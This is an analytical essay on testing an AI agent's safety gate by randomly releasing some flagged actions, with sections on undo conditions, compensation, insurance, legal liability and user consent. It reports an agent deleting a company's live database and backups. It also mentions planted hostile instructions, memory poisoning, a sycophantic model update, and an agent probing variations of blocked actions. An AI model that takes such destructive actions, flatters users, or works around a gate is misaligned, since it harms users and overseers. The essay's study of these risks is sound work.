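In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire live database and the backups of PocketOS, a company that mainly serves car rental firms. The deletion took about nine seconds and led to 30 hours of chaos, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

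TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* includes an account from Jeremy Crane, the founder of the startup, PocketOS. He said that the hosting company, Railway, kept PocketOS's backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and that a single call could wipe both without asking for confirmation. The agent also had an access token with broad permissions, which let it reach the live system from a task in a test environment. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand.

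Crane later said that the data was back, so in Waghmare and Sufi's terms the deletion was hard to recover from but not strictly irreversible. A checklist that covered only whether a backup existed would have classed it as restorable, but a backup gives no protection if the action it guards against can also destroy it. Recovering the data also could not give PocketOS or its customers back the 30 hours they had lost.

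### When the harm comes to light

A mistake can be undone only if someone notices it in time. Suppose the example company's agent orders printer paper from an unfamiliar supplier that accepts returns for 14 days. The paper is the wrong size, but nobody opens the box until day 30, and the supplier refuses to take it back. The company logged the order as reversible, but in practice it was irreversible from day 15.

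An undo therefore works only if:

detection delay + time needed to carry out the undo < undo window

If the company needs three days to arrange a return, it has to notice the mistake within the first 11 days. Suppose it notices 70% of bad orders by then. It can reverse at most those orders, and the other 30% are effectively irreversible.

The company should compare the 14-day window with the slowest plausible detection time, not the average. If seven mistakes in ten surface on day 2 and the other three on day 25, the average delay is about nine days, which is well within the window, but the company would miss the deadline for three mistakes in ten.

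A 30-day refund window would be too short if the only warning were a card dispute, which Manapat said could take two months.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long agents' mistakes take to surface. Waghmare and Sufi's format for describing tools has a field for how long an action can be undone, but they did not test what happens when a backup or a return period expires.

The company knows which actions it has released, so it can have someone check each one within a few days instead of waiting for complaints. At ten minutes each, checking 240 actions a month would take 40 hours. The checks would also supply most of the results the test is meant to collect. They would work well for a paper order, which someone can open and look at, but less well for harm that only a customer can see.

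Some actions can be undone only until a particular event happens, rather than until a set date. The undo window for a file edit may close when a colleague changes the same line, and the window for a message closes when the recipient opens it. The company doesn't know how long these windows will last, so it cannot compare them with its detection delay. It should treat such an action as irreversible unless it controls the event.

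Mistakes in an agent's long-term memory are particularly hard to undo. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They warn that a false or malicious memory can lie unused and then affect the agent's behaviour long after the attacker has gone. Deleting the original record may not help if the agent has already copied it into a summary. A released action should therefore not write to long-term memory.

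### Rules for eligibility

These problems lead to four conditions that an action has to meet before it can enter the random draw:

- **A rehearsed undo.** Someone has run the undo on a copy of the system and checked the result, including a case in which another person made a later change.
- **A captured prior state.** The software has confirmed that it saved everything the undo needs, in a place that the agent cannot alter or delete.
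- **A long enough window.** The undo window is longer than the slowest plausible detection plus the time needed to carry out the undo.
- **No disclosure to outsiders.** The action does not give outsiders information that the deployer might later want back.

If any condition fails, the action stays blocked. Waghmare and Sufi's system similarly returns an action to its stricter class when it cannot confirm a saved copy.

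The rehearsal should include running the undo twice, because a dropped connection could lead the software to repeat a refund. One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents' ability to recover separately from their ability to do the task, builds this key from the task, the tool and the details of the call. This assumes that a second identical call in the same task is always a repeat, so a customer owed two separate $20 refunds could receive only one.

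Disclosure can be hard to spot because an action that looks like reading can also send data. When an agent opens a web page, the address it requests can carry private data to the page's owner. In recorded runs of simulated attacks, Waghmare and Sufi identified 29 actions that had served the attacker. A rule that stopped every action classed as a write would have caught 18 of them, and one that also treated web requests as possible disclosures would have caught all 29.

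The disclosure condition should be read to allow the details that a transaction needs, as long as the worst harm someone could do with them stays within the severity cap. A ban on all disclosure would rule out every purchase, since a supplier has to know what to send and where. The example company could give a new supplier its office address, but not a list of its customers.

A mistaken refund is another awkward case, because the company cannot count on the customer to return the money. But only the company loses anything, and it can write off the known amount against its loss budget. The reversibility rule exists mainly to protect other people, so it seems reasonable to allow refunds that the budget can cover.

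An action can meet all four conditions and still be part of an attack. Waghmare and Sufi found 59 cases in the recorded runs where an agent had added text to a file, and judged that a private saved copy could have reversed 15 of them. Fourteen of those 15 came from runs in which researchers had planted hostile instructions. The severity cap therefore has to apply even to actions that look easy to undo.

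### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public interface. Claude classified each call from its context.

It has several weaknesses. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying calls, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. Some of the calls may have been simulations or security tests. Almost half came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits that are easy to reverse.

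Anthropic also had to judge each call separately because it could not link calls into sessions, which could hide some irreversible sequences. For example, an agent that deletes a backup and then the original destroys the data, but each deletion looks recoverable to someone who assumes the other copy still exists.

The 0.8% figure is far below the 21.5% of tools in Waghmare and Sufi's most severe class, but the two are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. An agent may, for example, read a hundred files for every e-mail it sends.

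Neither figure gives the share of irreversible actions among the actions a gate flags. Suppose agents make a million calls, of which 8,000 are irreversible, and the gate flags 10,000. If the gate ignored reversibility, about 80 of the flagged calls would be irreversible, or 0.8%. If it caught half of the irreversible calls, the share would be 40%, and if it caught all of them, 80%.

The true share is probably well above 0.8%, because designers build gates to stop this kind of action. The default block list for Claude Code, for instance, includes several kinds of permanent deletion. A deployer can measure its own share, without releasing any actions, by having people check a random sample of flagged actions against the four conditions.

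## Making the deployer pay for the losses

Someone can still lose money or time after an action is successfully undone. Suppose a customer of the example company asks to exchange a faulty $120 jacket. The agent proposes a refund instead, the gate flags it, and the random draw releases it. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the jacket has sold out. The customer has the $120 back but spends an hour finding the same jacket elsewhere for $150. Under a make-whole commitment, the company would pay for the extra $30 and the lost hour, whether or not it had been careless.

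### Where the money comes from

A make-whole commitment is a kind of indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's loss. The other three arrangements below are ways to make sure the money is available.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indemnity | The deployer promises to pay other people's losses | The deployer may be unable or unwilling to pay |
| Self-insurance | The deployer pays from its own funds, usually from a reserve | The reserve may be too small, and the deployer can spend it on something else |
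| Third-party policy | An insurer pays what the deployer legally owes to others, in return for a premium | The insurer may reject the claim or pay only part of it |
| Escrow | An independent party holds the money and pays it out when agreed conditions are met | The money runs out when losses exceed the deposit |

The example company could put its monthly loss budget of $50,000 in escrow. If losses can take two months to appear, as with disputed card payments, each month's deposit has to stay there for at least two months after that month ends. The company would then have about $150,000 in escrow at any time.

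The deposit should not limit what the company owes. If a mis-scored action did $100,000 of damage, the company would still have to pay all of it. Before the test, it should therefore show that it could afford a loss well above its caps. The UK's financial regulator has considered a similar option, in which firms testing new products compensate customers for their losses and prove that they have the capital to do so.

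### What the commitment should promise

The commitment should cover four kinds of loss:

- Direct losses are money or property lost in the action itself, such as a payment to the wrong person.
- Consequential losses follow from the action, such as an overdraft fee or the extra $30 for the jacket.
- Lost time includes the hours someone spends discovering and fixing the mistake.
- Distress includes worry and embarrassment.

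A fixed rate for time, say $25 an hour, would spare people from proving what they earn. A small fixed payment for distress would avoid intrusive questions. With $20 for distress, the jacket customer would receive $75. Anyone who can show a larger loss should get the difference.

Outsiders need the same protection as users. They may have no right to enforce a contract between the deployer and its users, so the deployer should promise to compensate anyone harmed by a released action.

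The log is proof that the deployer released an action, but not that the action caused a particular loss. To establish that, the deployer has to work out what would have happened if the gate had blocked the action as usual. After the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, Codex either found a safer route or asked the user. The jacket agent might also have asked the customer, who would then have got the exchange before the jacket sold out. Since the deployer holds the records, it should pay unless it can show that the loss would have happened anyway.

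The example company already plans to check every released action, so it could pay for any obvious loss within a day or two of finding it, without waiting for a claim. This matters most for outsiders, who may not know that an agent was involved. The company can see the mistaken refund in its own records but not the hour of shopping, so it would also have to ask the customer.

Someone who accepts a payment should not have to give up the right to sue for more. If the company and the customer disagree about the amount, an independent person should decide.

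### Whether compensation makes the test permissible

The case for running the test on the strength of the commitment alone would go like this:

1. A released action wrongs somebody only if it leaves them worse off.
2. Money can make up for every loss that a released action causes.
3. The deployer will find everyone who loses something and pay them in full.
4. Therefore the test wrongs nobody, and the deployer may run it.

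The promise to find everyone is hard to keep because the deployer doesn't know about some of the people who lose out, such as a guest the hotel turned away while an agent held the room.

Money can plausibly make up for a wrong refund, but not for a death, and probably not for the exposure of somebody's medical history. The eligibility rules should exclude actions that could cause harm money can't repair, but the scorer will sometimes misjudge one, and the deployer can then pay a large sum and still leave the person much worse off.

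Even if the deployer could repay every loss in full, it might still wrong people by releasing actions without asking them. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why a society should not let people do anything they like to each other, as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

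One of Nozick's arguments is that people would fear some harms even if they were sure of being compensated. Most people would dread having an arm broken, for example, and those who escaped would have gone through the same fear and received nothing. Nozick separates such harms from ones that people do not fear once they know they will be compensated. A wrong $120 refund seems to be the second kind, and a severity cap is a way to limit the test to harms of that kind. But users will be relaxed about the test only if they trust the cap.

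Nozick also objects to how compensation divides the gains. Someone who is paid exactly what they lost gains nothing, but if the other party had needed their permission first, they could have bargained for a share of the benefit. The jacket customer gets $75 for $75 of trouble, while the company gets information about its gate that may be worth far more. Customers who stay may later benefit from a gate that blocks fewer harmless requests, but customers who have left and outsiders who never used the agent will not.

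The company could share the gains by paying something for every released action, even when nothing goes wrong. If one release in ten fails and costs $200, the average loss is $20 per release. Paying that amount to each affected person would cost $4,800 a month on top of the compensation. This would be fairer, but the company would still set the price without asking the people affected.

Some people would refuse to take part at any price, perhaps because they object to a company experimenting on them, and paying them afterwards doesn't address that objection.

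*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, offers a way to decide when asking first is necessary. It distinguishes two ways of protecting what people have. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage the thing and then pay an amount set by an outsider, such as a court. Liability rules are useful when bargaining in advance would be impractical. A driver, for example, cannot negotiate with everyone who might be in an accident.

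A make-whole commitment on its own would put users under a liability rule, meaning the company could expose them to losses without their consent as long as it compensated them. That is hard to justify, because the company could ask for consent when users sign up. It has a better excuse for not asking outsiders, since it often cannot tell in advance whom a released action will affect, but outsiders also have the least to gain from the test.

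Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law punishes thieves rather than only charging them for the goods. If payment were the only consequence, a thief could turn any property rule into a liability rule by paying when caught. A deployer that ignores the question of consent because it can afford the compensation would be doing something similar, even though it does not want the action to cause harm.

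Compensation alone therefore does not justify the test. It is still necessary, because without it other people would bear the losses. The deployer would also need agreement from the people it can ask, and caps strict enough that those it cannot ask have little to fear.

### Compensation for injuries in clinical trials

Medical research follows roughly this pattern, since a clinical trial normally needs participants' consent and approval from an independent ethics committee even with a promise of compensation.

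The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 requires each member state to have a system for compensating injured participants, through insurance, a guarantee or something similar. US federal rules do not require sponsors to pay, but for research with more than minimal risk, researchers must tell participants whether compensation or treatment is available. Under the same rules, the consent form may not ask participants to waive their legal rights.

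In Britain, guidelines from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry say that a sponsor should compensate an injured participant if the clinical trial probably caused the injury, without proof of negligence. But they limit payment to serious and lasting injuries, not temporary pain or curable complaints. The guidelines are not legally binding in themselves.

A make-whole commitment would be more generous, since it would cover even an hour of somebody's time. It should also be easier to administer, because an agent's log records exactly what the agent did and when, whereas trial participants are often already ill and doctors may struggle to separate the effects of the drug from those of the disease. Somebody would still have to judge what would have happened if the agent's action had been blocked.

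A sponsor's ability to pay matters as much as its promise to pay. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after taking TGN1412, an experimental drug from the German company TeGenero. The company filed for insolvency within months. A small start-up running an agent test could fail as quickly after one badly scored action, which is a reason to require escrow or insurance from the start.

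### Incentives

If the deployer pays for the losses, releasing too many actions costs it money. Doubling the release probability would raise the example company's expected bill from $4,800 to $9,600 a month. The company may think the extra information is worth the higher bill, so it still needs a loss budget.

Insurance can weaken this incentive because people take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) draws on cyber insurance research that treats a policy as a way to influence the customer's security as well as to transfer the loss. The example company could keep its incentive by paying every loss within the caps itself and insuring only against larger ones.

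Users who expect the company to pay for mistakes might also take less care, for example by giving the agent vaguer instructions. The effect is probably small, because the gate still blocks 98% of eligible flagged actions. Fraud is a greater concern. A dishonest customer could make many odd requests in the hope that one would run and produce a claim. At a 2% release probability, getting one release would take an average of 50 distinct flagged requests. The per-user cap would limit the exposure, and the company could refuse to pay for losses that a customer caused deliberately.

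The most worrying incentive is the deployer's, to undercount losses. The deployer pays for each harm, but it also decides which results count as harms and then publishes the findings. Missing a loss would save it money and make the test look safer.

An audit can remove the saving from hiding a loss if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an auditor checks a share *a* of released actions and charges *m* times any hidden loss. Hiding a loss *L* then costs the company *a* × *m* × *L* on average, while reporting it costs *L*, so hiding costs more only if *m* is greater than 1/*a*. If the auditor checks 10% of released actions, the penalty must be more than ten times the loss. This assumes the auditor always recognises a hidden loss, which is optimistic when only the customer knows about it.

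The people who assess outcomes for the research should also work separately from those who approve payments. Otherwise, customers might exaggerate harm to get a payout and the company might play it down to avoid one, which would distort the results.

### American Express's purchase protection

Amex Agent Purchase Protection comes closest to a make-whole commitment of the arrangements companies have announced. American Express announced it in April 2026 as protection for cardholders when an AI agent buys the wrong thing.

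American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions for the protection, which applies to US credit cards issued by the company. The agent must be registered with American Express and connected to its developer kit. It must also have sent the company a record of what the cardholder wanted, which the cardholder has authenticated. A purchase that departs from this record counts as an agent error.

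The cardholder must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express then covers the full price and "other reasonable charges" that the cardholder incurred directly because of the error. It may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" option. It can also change the terms or suspend agent purchases at any time.

The protection does not appear to be in force as of early December 2026. American Express said it would offer it "in the future", with full terms to follow. The first product to use the developer kit is OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent prepare an order and pay for it. In *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, Apetrei (2026) reports that users confirm each purchase before checkout and that their cards' usual benefits and protections apply. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI also promises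 to preserve existing protections for eligible disputes.

A make-whole commitment would have to go further than the Amex terms, which require a claim and include no provision for compensating time or distress. The terms protect the cardholder but not outsiders. They also depend on a clear record of what the user wanted, but a gate often flags an action because the request was vague.

American Express has a commercial reason to accept the cost. Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, said that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more transactions to the network (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). The company also already has a system for handling disputes. A deployer running a holdout would get information for its money instead of sales, and might have to build a claims process from scratch.

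Wells Fargo has taken the opposite approach and told customers that they are responsible for how their AI agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes a practical difficulty for banks, which may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A deployer does not have this excuse, because it can see the request, the proposed action and the gate's verdict.

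### An escrow and underwriting scheme

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal scheme called the Agentic Risk Standard. It separates the agent's fee from any money the agent handles. The fee sits in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. The user can pay an underwriter a premium to insure the money at risk. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to post collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent fails.

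In their example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. Andy puts a $2 fee in escrow and pays a 20-cent premium, and the provider posts $1 of collateral. If the agent fails in a way the agreement covers, the underwriter repays Andy's loss up to an agreed limit. If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead, but without cover.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure probability of 15%. The premium in the simulation was:

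premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

Here *p* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, *M* is the money at risk, *D* is the collateral and *λ* is the underwriter's markup. The collateral rises steeply once the estimated risk passes a chosen level.

With perfect risk estimates and no markup, users chose cover in 44.6% of transactions, and their average loss fell by 61% compared with a market without underwriting. With a 100% markup, they chose cover in only 12.6% of transactions, and their average loss fell by 24%. Neither figure for losses includes the premiums users paid. Without a markup, premiums should on average equal what the underwriter pays out, so the users' net gain is much smaller than 61%. That gain comes mainly from the providers' collateral and from risky transactions that never went ahead.

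In the run without a markup, the underwriter ended 1,412 units in debt. This was probably bad luck, since it should break even on average under those assumptions. But an underwriter with accurate prices can still fail if it has no reserve.

Poor risk estimates did far more damage. When the underwriter missed all the actual risk, premiums looked cheap, 82% of transactions were insured, and the underwriter finished 67,483 units in debt. Users' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, in the runs where the underwriter badly underestimated risk. A real underwriter would have run out of money and left many of those users unpaid.

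Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation used invented failure rates. The rates also stayed the same whether or not anyone was covered for losses, so the results cannot show whether compensation makes people careless.

A deployer running a pass-through holdout could reuse the escrow and the independent evaluator, but should not charge the optional premium, because users would then be paying for protection from the deployer's own experiment. The deployer would also have to remove the limit on payments, since users need the most help when an action does more harm than the deployer predicted.

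### Whether a deployer can insure the losses

Insurance is poor value for losses within the caps. The example company expects to lose about $4,800 a month, and an insurer with a 30% markup would charge about $6,240 to cover it. The company would do better to pay these losses itself. Insurance would be useful for the rare $100,000 mistake, though that loss is the hardest to price.

A business's general liability policy would usually not cover a wrong refund or a deleted file. The standard US form covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and does not count electronic data as tangible. Technology errors and omissions policies, which cover failures in a company's technology products and services, are better suited to customers' financial losses.

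The standard general liability form also excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". A deployer does not intend a released action to cause harm, and may think each one will probably turn out well. But if one in ten fails, 240 releases will almost certainly produce some failures, and an insurer could argue that the deployer expected them. Courts have interpreted this exclusion differently, so the deployer should not rely on winning that argument.

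A make-whole commitment creates two further insurance problems because it involves a contractual promise to pay and quick payments without a claim. The standard form excludes many liabilities that the policyholder has taken on by contract. Under the same form, a policyholder who makes a voluntary payment without the insurer's consent generally bears the cost. The deployer would need the insurer to agree to both the promise and the payments before the test begins.

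New insurance exclusions for AI add to the problem. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for US insurers, published optional exclusion forms that took effect in January 2026. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for advertising injury. The third applies to completed operations, meaning harm that appears after a business has finished a job.

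The exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code (Big “I”, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). An agent built on a language model would almost certainly meet this definition. Insurance Business reports 4,078 records of insurers' filings related to the exclusions, nearly all for types of cover that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

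Other insurers are adding explicit cover for AI. Zhu describes three approaches in the market: stretching existing policies, adding AI clauses to them, and writing dedicated AI policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, certifies and insures agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's approach centres on a safety framework called AIUC-1.

AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude it. Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think the warnings are overstated, and that AIUC profits from demand for specialist cover. Even so, the report's warning about disputes seems sound. When an agent causes harm, the business may blame the developer, and the developer may say the business set the agent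 up badly.

A holdout would avoid some of the usual difficulties in pricing this risk. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li names thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour as the main ones. A holdout produces a detailed log, a known number of releases and a record of how each one turned out. The remaining uncertainty is how often the scorer lets through an action much worse than the cap allows. An insurer might cover that risk if the policy named the test, but it would have little data at first.

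### Negligence claims and punitive damages

A customer who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. If a released action caused the harm, the company cannot claim it had no warning, because its log records the flag. The customer's lawyers could probably obtain that log.

The company can reasonably reply that a flag does not mean an action is dangerous, that most flags may be false alarms, and that the caps, the rehearsed undo and the promise of payment are evidence of care. This reply is strong if a $120 refund goes wrong, but much weaker if the action seriously injures somebody, because the company could have prevented the injury by letting its safeguard block the action. On balance, the record probably increases the company's exposure to negligence claims.

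Punitive damages require something worse than carelessness. In California, a customer must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety. A company generally owes punitive damages only if a senior manager authorised or approved the conduct. Managers would presumably have approved the holdout, so the customer could easily prove approval.

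The Ford Pinto case shows how a record of known danger can hurt a company. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford after a fuel-tank fire. There was evidence that managers knew about the danger and decided against inexpensive fixes. A deployer that capped harm at $200 and repaid it promptly would be in a very different position from Ford's, but the difference would be smaller if earlier releases had shown that the scorer was missing serious harms and the company kept releasing actions.

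The company could not count on insurance to cover punitive damages. California does not allow insurers to cover them, and ISO's recent forms include a new exclusion for them, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages more broadly, to make AI developers pay for risks too large to insure.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was at fault. The customer still has to prove the rest of the case.

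The new law would probably make little difference to a claim about a released action. Even without it, a deployer running a holdout would have a weak case for blaming an ordinary mistake on the agent's independence, because the agent only proposed the action and the deployer had chosen to let some flagged actions run.

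## Telling users and getting their consent

A promise to pay for losses does not give users a say in whether they take part. The customer who spent an hour replacing a jacket might rather have had the gate block the refund than receive $75 in compensation. To make that choice, the customer would need to know about the test before it started and be able to refuse.

### Five forms of notice

| Form | What a user can decide | Main weakness |
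| --- | --- | --- |
| General notice in the terms of service | Whether to use the agent at all | Few people read the terms, and some cannot easily go elsewhere |
| Opt-out | Whether to leave the test but keep using the agent | Silence counts as agreement, even from people who never saw the notice |
| Opt-in | Whether to join the test | Fewer people take part, and they may be unusual |
| Notice after a released action | Whether to have the action undone, claim for a loss or leave the test | It comes too late to refuse that action |
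| Public report of results | Whether to trust the deployer in future | It may appear months later and mostly describes averages |

A deployer can combine these, and probably should. But a notice after the event or a public report cannot replace a choice beforehand.

Requiring users to opt in gives them the most control but yields less data. Suppose only a tenth of the example company's customers join, and they account for a tenth of its 12,000 eligible actions a month. At a 2% release probability, the company would observe 24 released actions a month instead of 240. Raising the probability to 20% would bring the number back to 240, but each volunteer would face ten times the risk.

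A better method is to ask everyone a yes-or-no question at sign-up, with neither answer preselected and the same service either way. More people would probably say yes than would go looking for a setting. If a business buys the agent for its staff, the employees should get the question too, because the employer cannot judge what each of them is willing to risk.

### Experiments without consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

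The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but the policy did not mention research until Facebook added it four months later. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent and of any chance to opt out. The complaint was that nobody had asked the users, so the tiny effect on each person did not settle it.

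Researchers at the University of Zurich went further. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They included comments written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules and inform participants as far as possible. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

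The researchers kept the test secret, arguing that it would have been unrealistic if people had known about it. But after the moderators told the forum's members in April 2025, the backlash led the researchers to abandon plans to publish their findings.

Companies also test AI assistants on their users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had tested an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

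A second OpenAI test involved a safeguard. In September 2025, the company began switching some sensitive conversations to a different model, one message at a time. It had announced the plan in a blog post, but many users found out by noticing that the replies had changed, and some were angry.

None of these experiments released actions that a gate had blocked. A secret holdout would arguably be worse, because the deployer would tell users that the gate protects them while sometimes switching it off. The US Federal Trade Commission could treat that as a deceptive practice.

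### Whether people object to experiments as such

Some people may object more to the experiment itself than to its secrecy. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomised test to find out which was better, even when they had no reason to prefer either policy.

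Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation in *The minimum mean paradox*. Suppose two people score two policies from 1 (terrible) to 5 (fine). The first gives A a 5 and B a 1, and the second does the reverse, so each policy averages 3. If both people score an experiment comparing the policies as low as the policy they dislike, the experiment averages 1. It then looks much less popular than either policy, although neither person scored it below the policy they dislike.

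Heck and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking the same people to judge the policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. The effect may depend on the setting, though. Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) report that experiment aversion does not appear to generalize.

A pass-through holdout is a poor match for Meyer and colleagues' scenarios because its two policies are not equally acceptable. Many users would accept a gate that blocks every flagged action but object to one that lets them all through. They could object to the test simply because they object to the second policy.

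The deployer can ask a sample of users about three options: blocking all flagged refunds under $200, allowing them all, or allowing a random selection as a test. If people accept the first two but not the third, it might help to explain that nobody knows whether blocking or allowing is better. If they object to allowing the refunds at all, the deployer should accept that rather than look for more persuasive wording.

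### The UK regulator's approaches

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had to decide what to tell customers when it planned a scheme for testing new financial products on real people. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) considered four approaches to protecting them:

- **Informed consent.** As in a clinical trial, firms test only on customers who have agreed after hearing about the risks and the available compensation.
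- **Case-by-case terms.** Each firm proposes its own disclosure, protection and compensation, and the regulator decides whether they are good enough.
- **Ordinary rights.** Customers can complain to the firm and then to an ombudsman, and a national scheme covers them if the firm fails.
- **Full compensation.** The firm repays every loss, including investment losses, and proves in advance that it has the money.

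The FCA thought informed consent would suit only sophisticated customers, because others might not realise they had limited rights. It also warned that people who know about a test behave differently, and that cautious customers would opt out, which would distort the results further. Full compensation offered the most protection, but smaller firms might not be able to afford it. It could also distort results, since customers with nothing to lose may take more risks.

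The FCA preferred to set terms case by case, partly because it has a duty to promote competition and wanted small firms to be able to take part. This left room for tests on customers without their knowledge, which the FCA said it might consider if the safeguards were strong enough.

The FCA's later *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* set a firmer minimum. Retail consumers (ordinary members of the public) should not bear the risks of testing, so they always keep their rights to complain and to use the compensation scheme. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims. But the standards list disclosure as an extra safeguard that may be necessary, depending on the trial's size and risks, so retail consumers may still not know they are in a test.

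Some tests used notices to prevent harm as well as to inform people. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a firm that sent customers automated financial advice and told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. A qualified adviser checked the advice before the second message was sent. The regulator also made every firm plan how to close its test early with as little harm to customers as possible, and one firm used its plan when too few people signed up.

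A deployer could reasonably copy the British scheme's closing plan and its rule that ordinary users should not bear the risks. But the deployer should be stricter about disclosure, because a holdout removes a protection that users already have, whereas firms in the scheme were offering something new that customers had chosen to try.

### How disclosure changes the results

The regulator worries that the test will make blocked actions look safer than they are if cautious customers refuse to take part. Suppose half of the example company's 12,000 eligible actions come from cautious customers, whose requests are complicated. If released, 20% of those actions would go wrong, compared with 5% of everyone else's, so the true failure rate is 12.5%. If customers responsible for 80% of the cautious group's actions refuse, the eligible pool shrinks to 6,000 ordinary actions and 1,200 from cautious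 customers. The failure rate in that pool is only 7.5%.

The company can correct some of this because the gate still logs what it blocks for customers who refused. If it can sort customers into the two groups, it can weight each group's failure rate correctly and recover the 12.5%. This works only if the cautious customers who stayed in the test resemble those who refused. The report should at least give the number who refused and compare their flagged actions with everyone else's.

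Users who stay may watch the agent more closely. They will catch some mistakes sooner, so more undos will succeed and the losses will look smaller. But they may also report minor problems they would normally ignore, which makes the losses look larger. Some will write clearer instructions, so the gate will have fewer vague requests to flag.

Most of these problems get much worse if the company tells users which actions it has released. A customer who knows that a particular refund is part of the test will inspect that refund and not the others. The company then could not separate the effect of releasing the action from the effect of warning the customer about it.

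Medical trials usually tell everyone about the trial but not who is getting the real drug. Similarly, users could be told about the programme but not the result of the draw for each action. Everyone then watches equally closely, which keeps the comparison between released and blocked actions fair. The results still come from people who know about the test, and they may be more careful than people who don't.

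The company should keep the draw secret only briefly, so that customers hear about a released action while they can still reverse it. It could check the action and record the outcome on day three, then tell the customer the same day. If it finds a loss sooner, it should tell the customer immediately.

It could also measure the effect of the notice, for example by sending it to a random half of customers a month before the rest. It would release no blocked actions until everyone had received the notice and answered, so nobody would be in the test without knowing. Any difference between the two halves in the number or type of flagged actions would be due to the notice.

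The agent may read the notice too. A support agent might find it on the company's website, or a user might paste it into a conversation. An agent that learns some blocked actions are let through might try more variations of a blocked action, or become more careful. Either change would alter the actions that reach the gate. The company can keep the notice out of the agent's instructions and send follow-up messages by e-mail instead of in the chat. It can do little about its public reports, which may end up in the training data of later models.

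### What an adequate notice would say

A notice for the example company's customers might read:

> Our support assistant is an AI agent. A safety check blocks some of the things it tries to do, such as giving a refund that you may not have asked for. We don't know how often the check is wrong. To find out, we would like to let a small share of the blocked actions go ahead: about 2 in every 100 of those that qualify.
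>
> An action qualifies only if we think we can put it right and it could do no more than $200 of harm. We will sometimes misjudge this. If the test costs you money or time, we will pay you back in full, even if we weren't careless. You keep all your legal rights.
>
> We won't tell you in advance which actions are part of the test. We will tell you within three days afterwards, and explain how to reverse the action or claim for a loss.
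>
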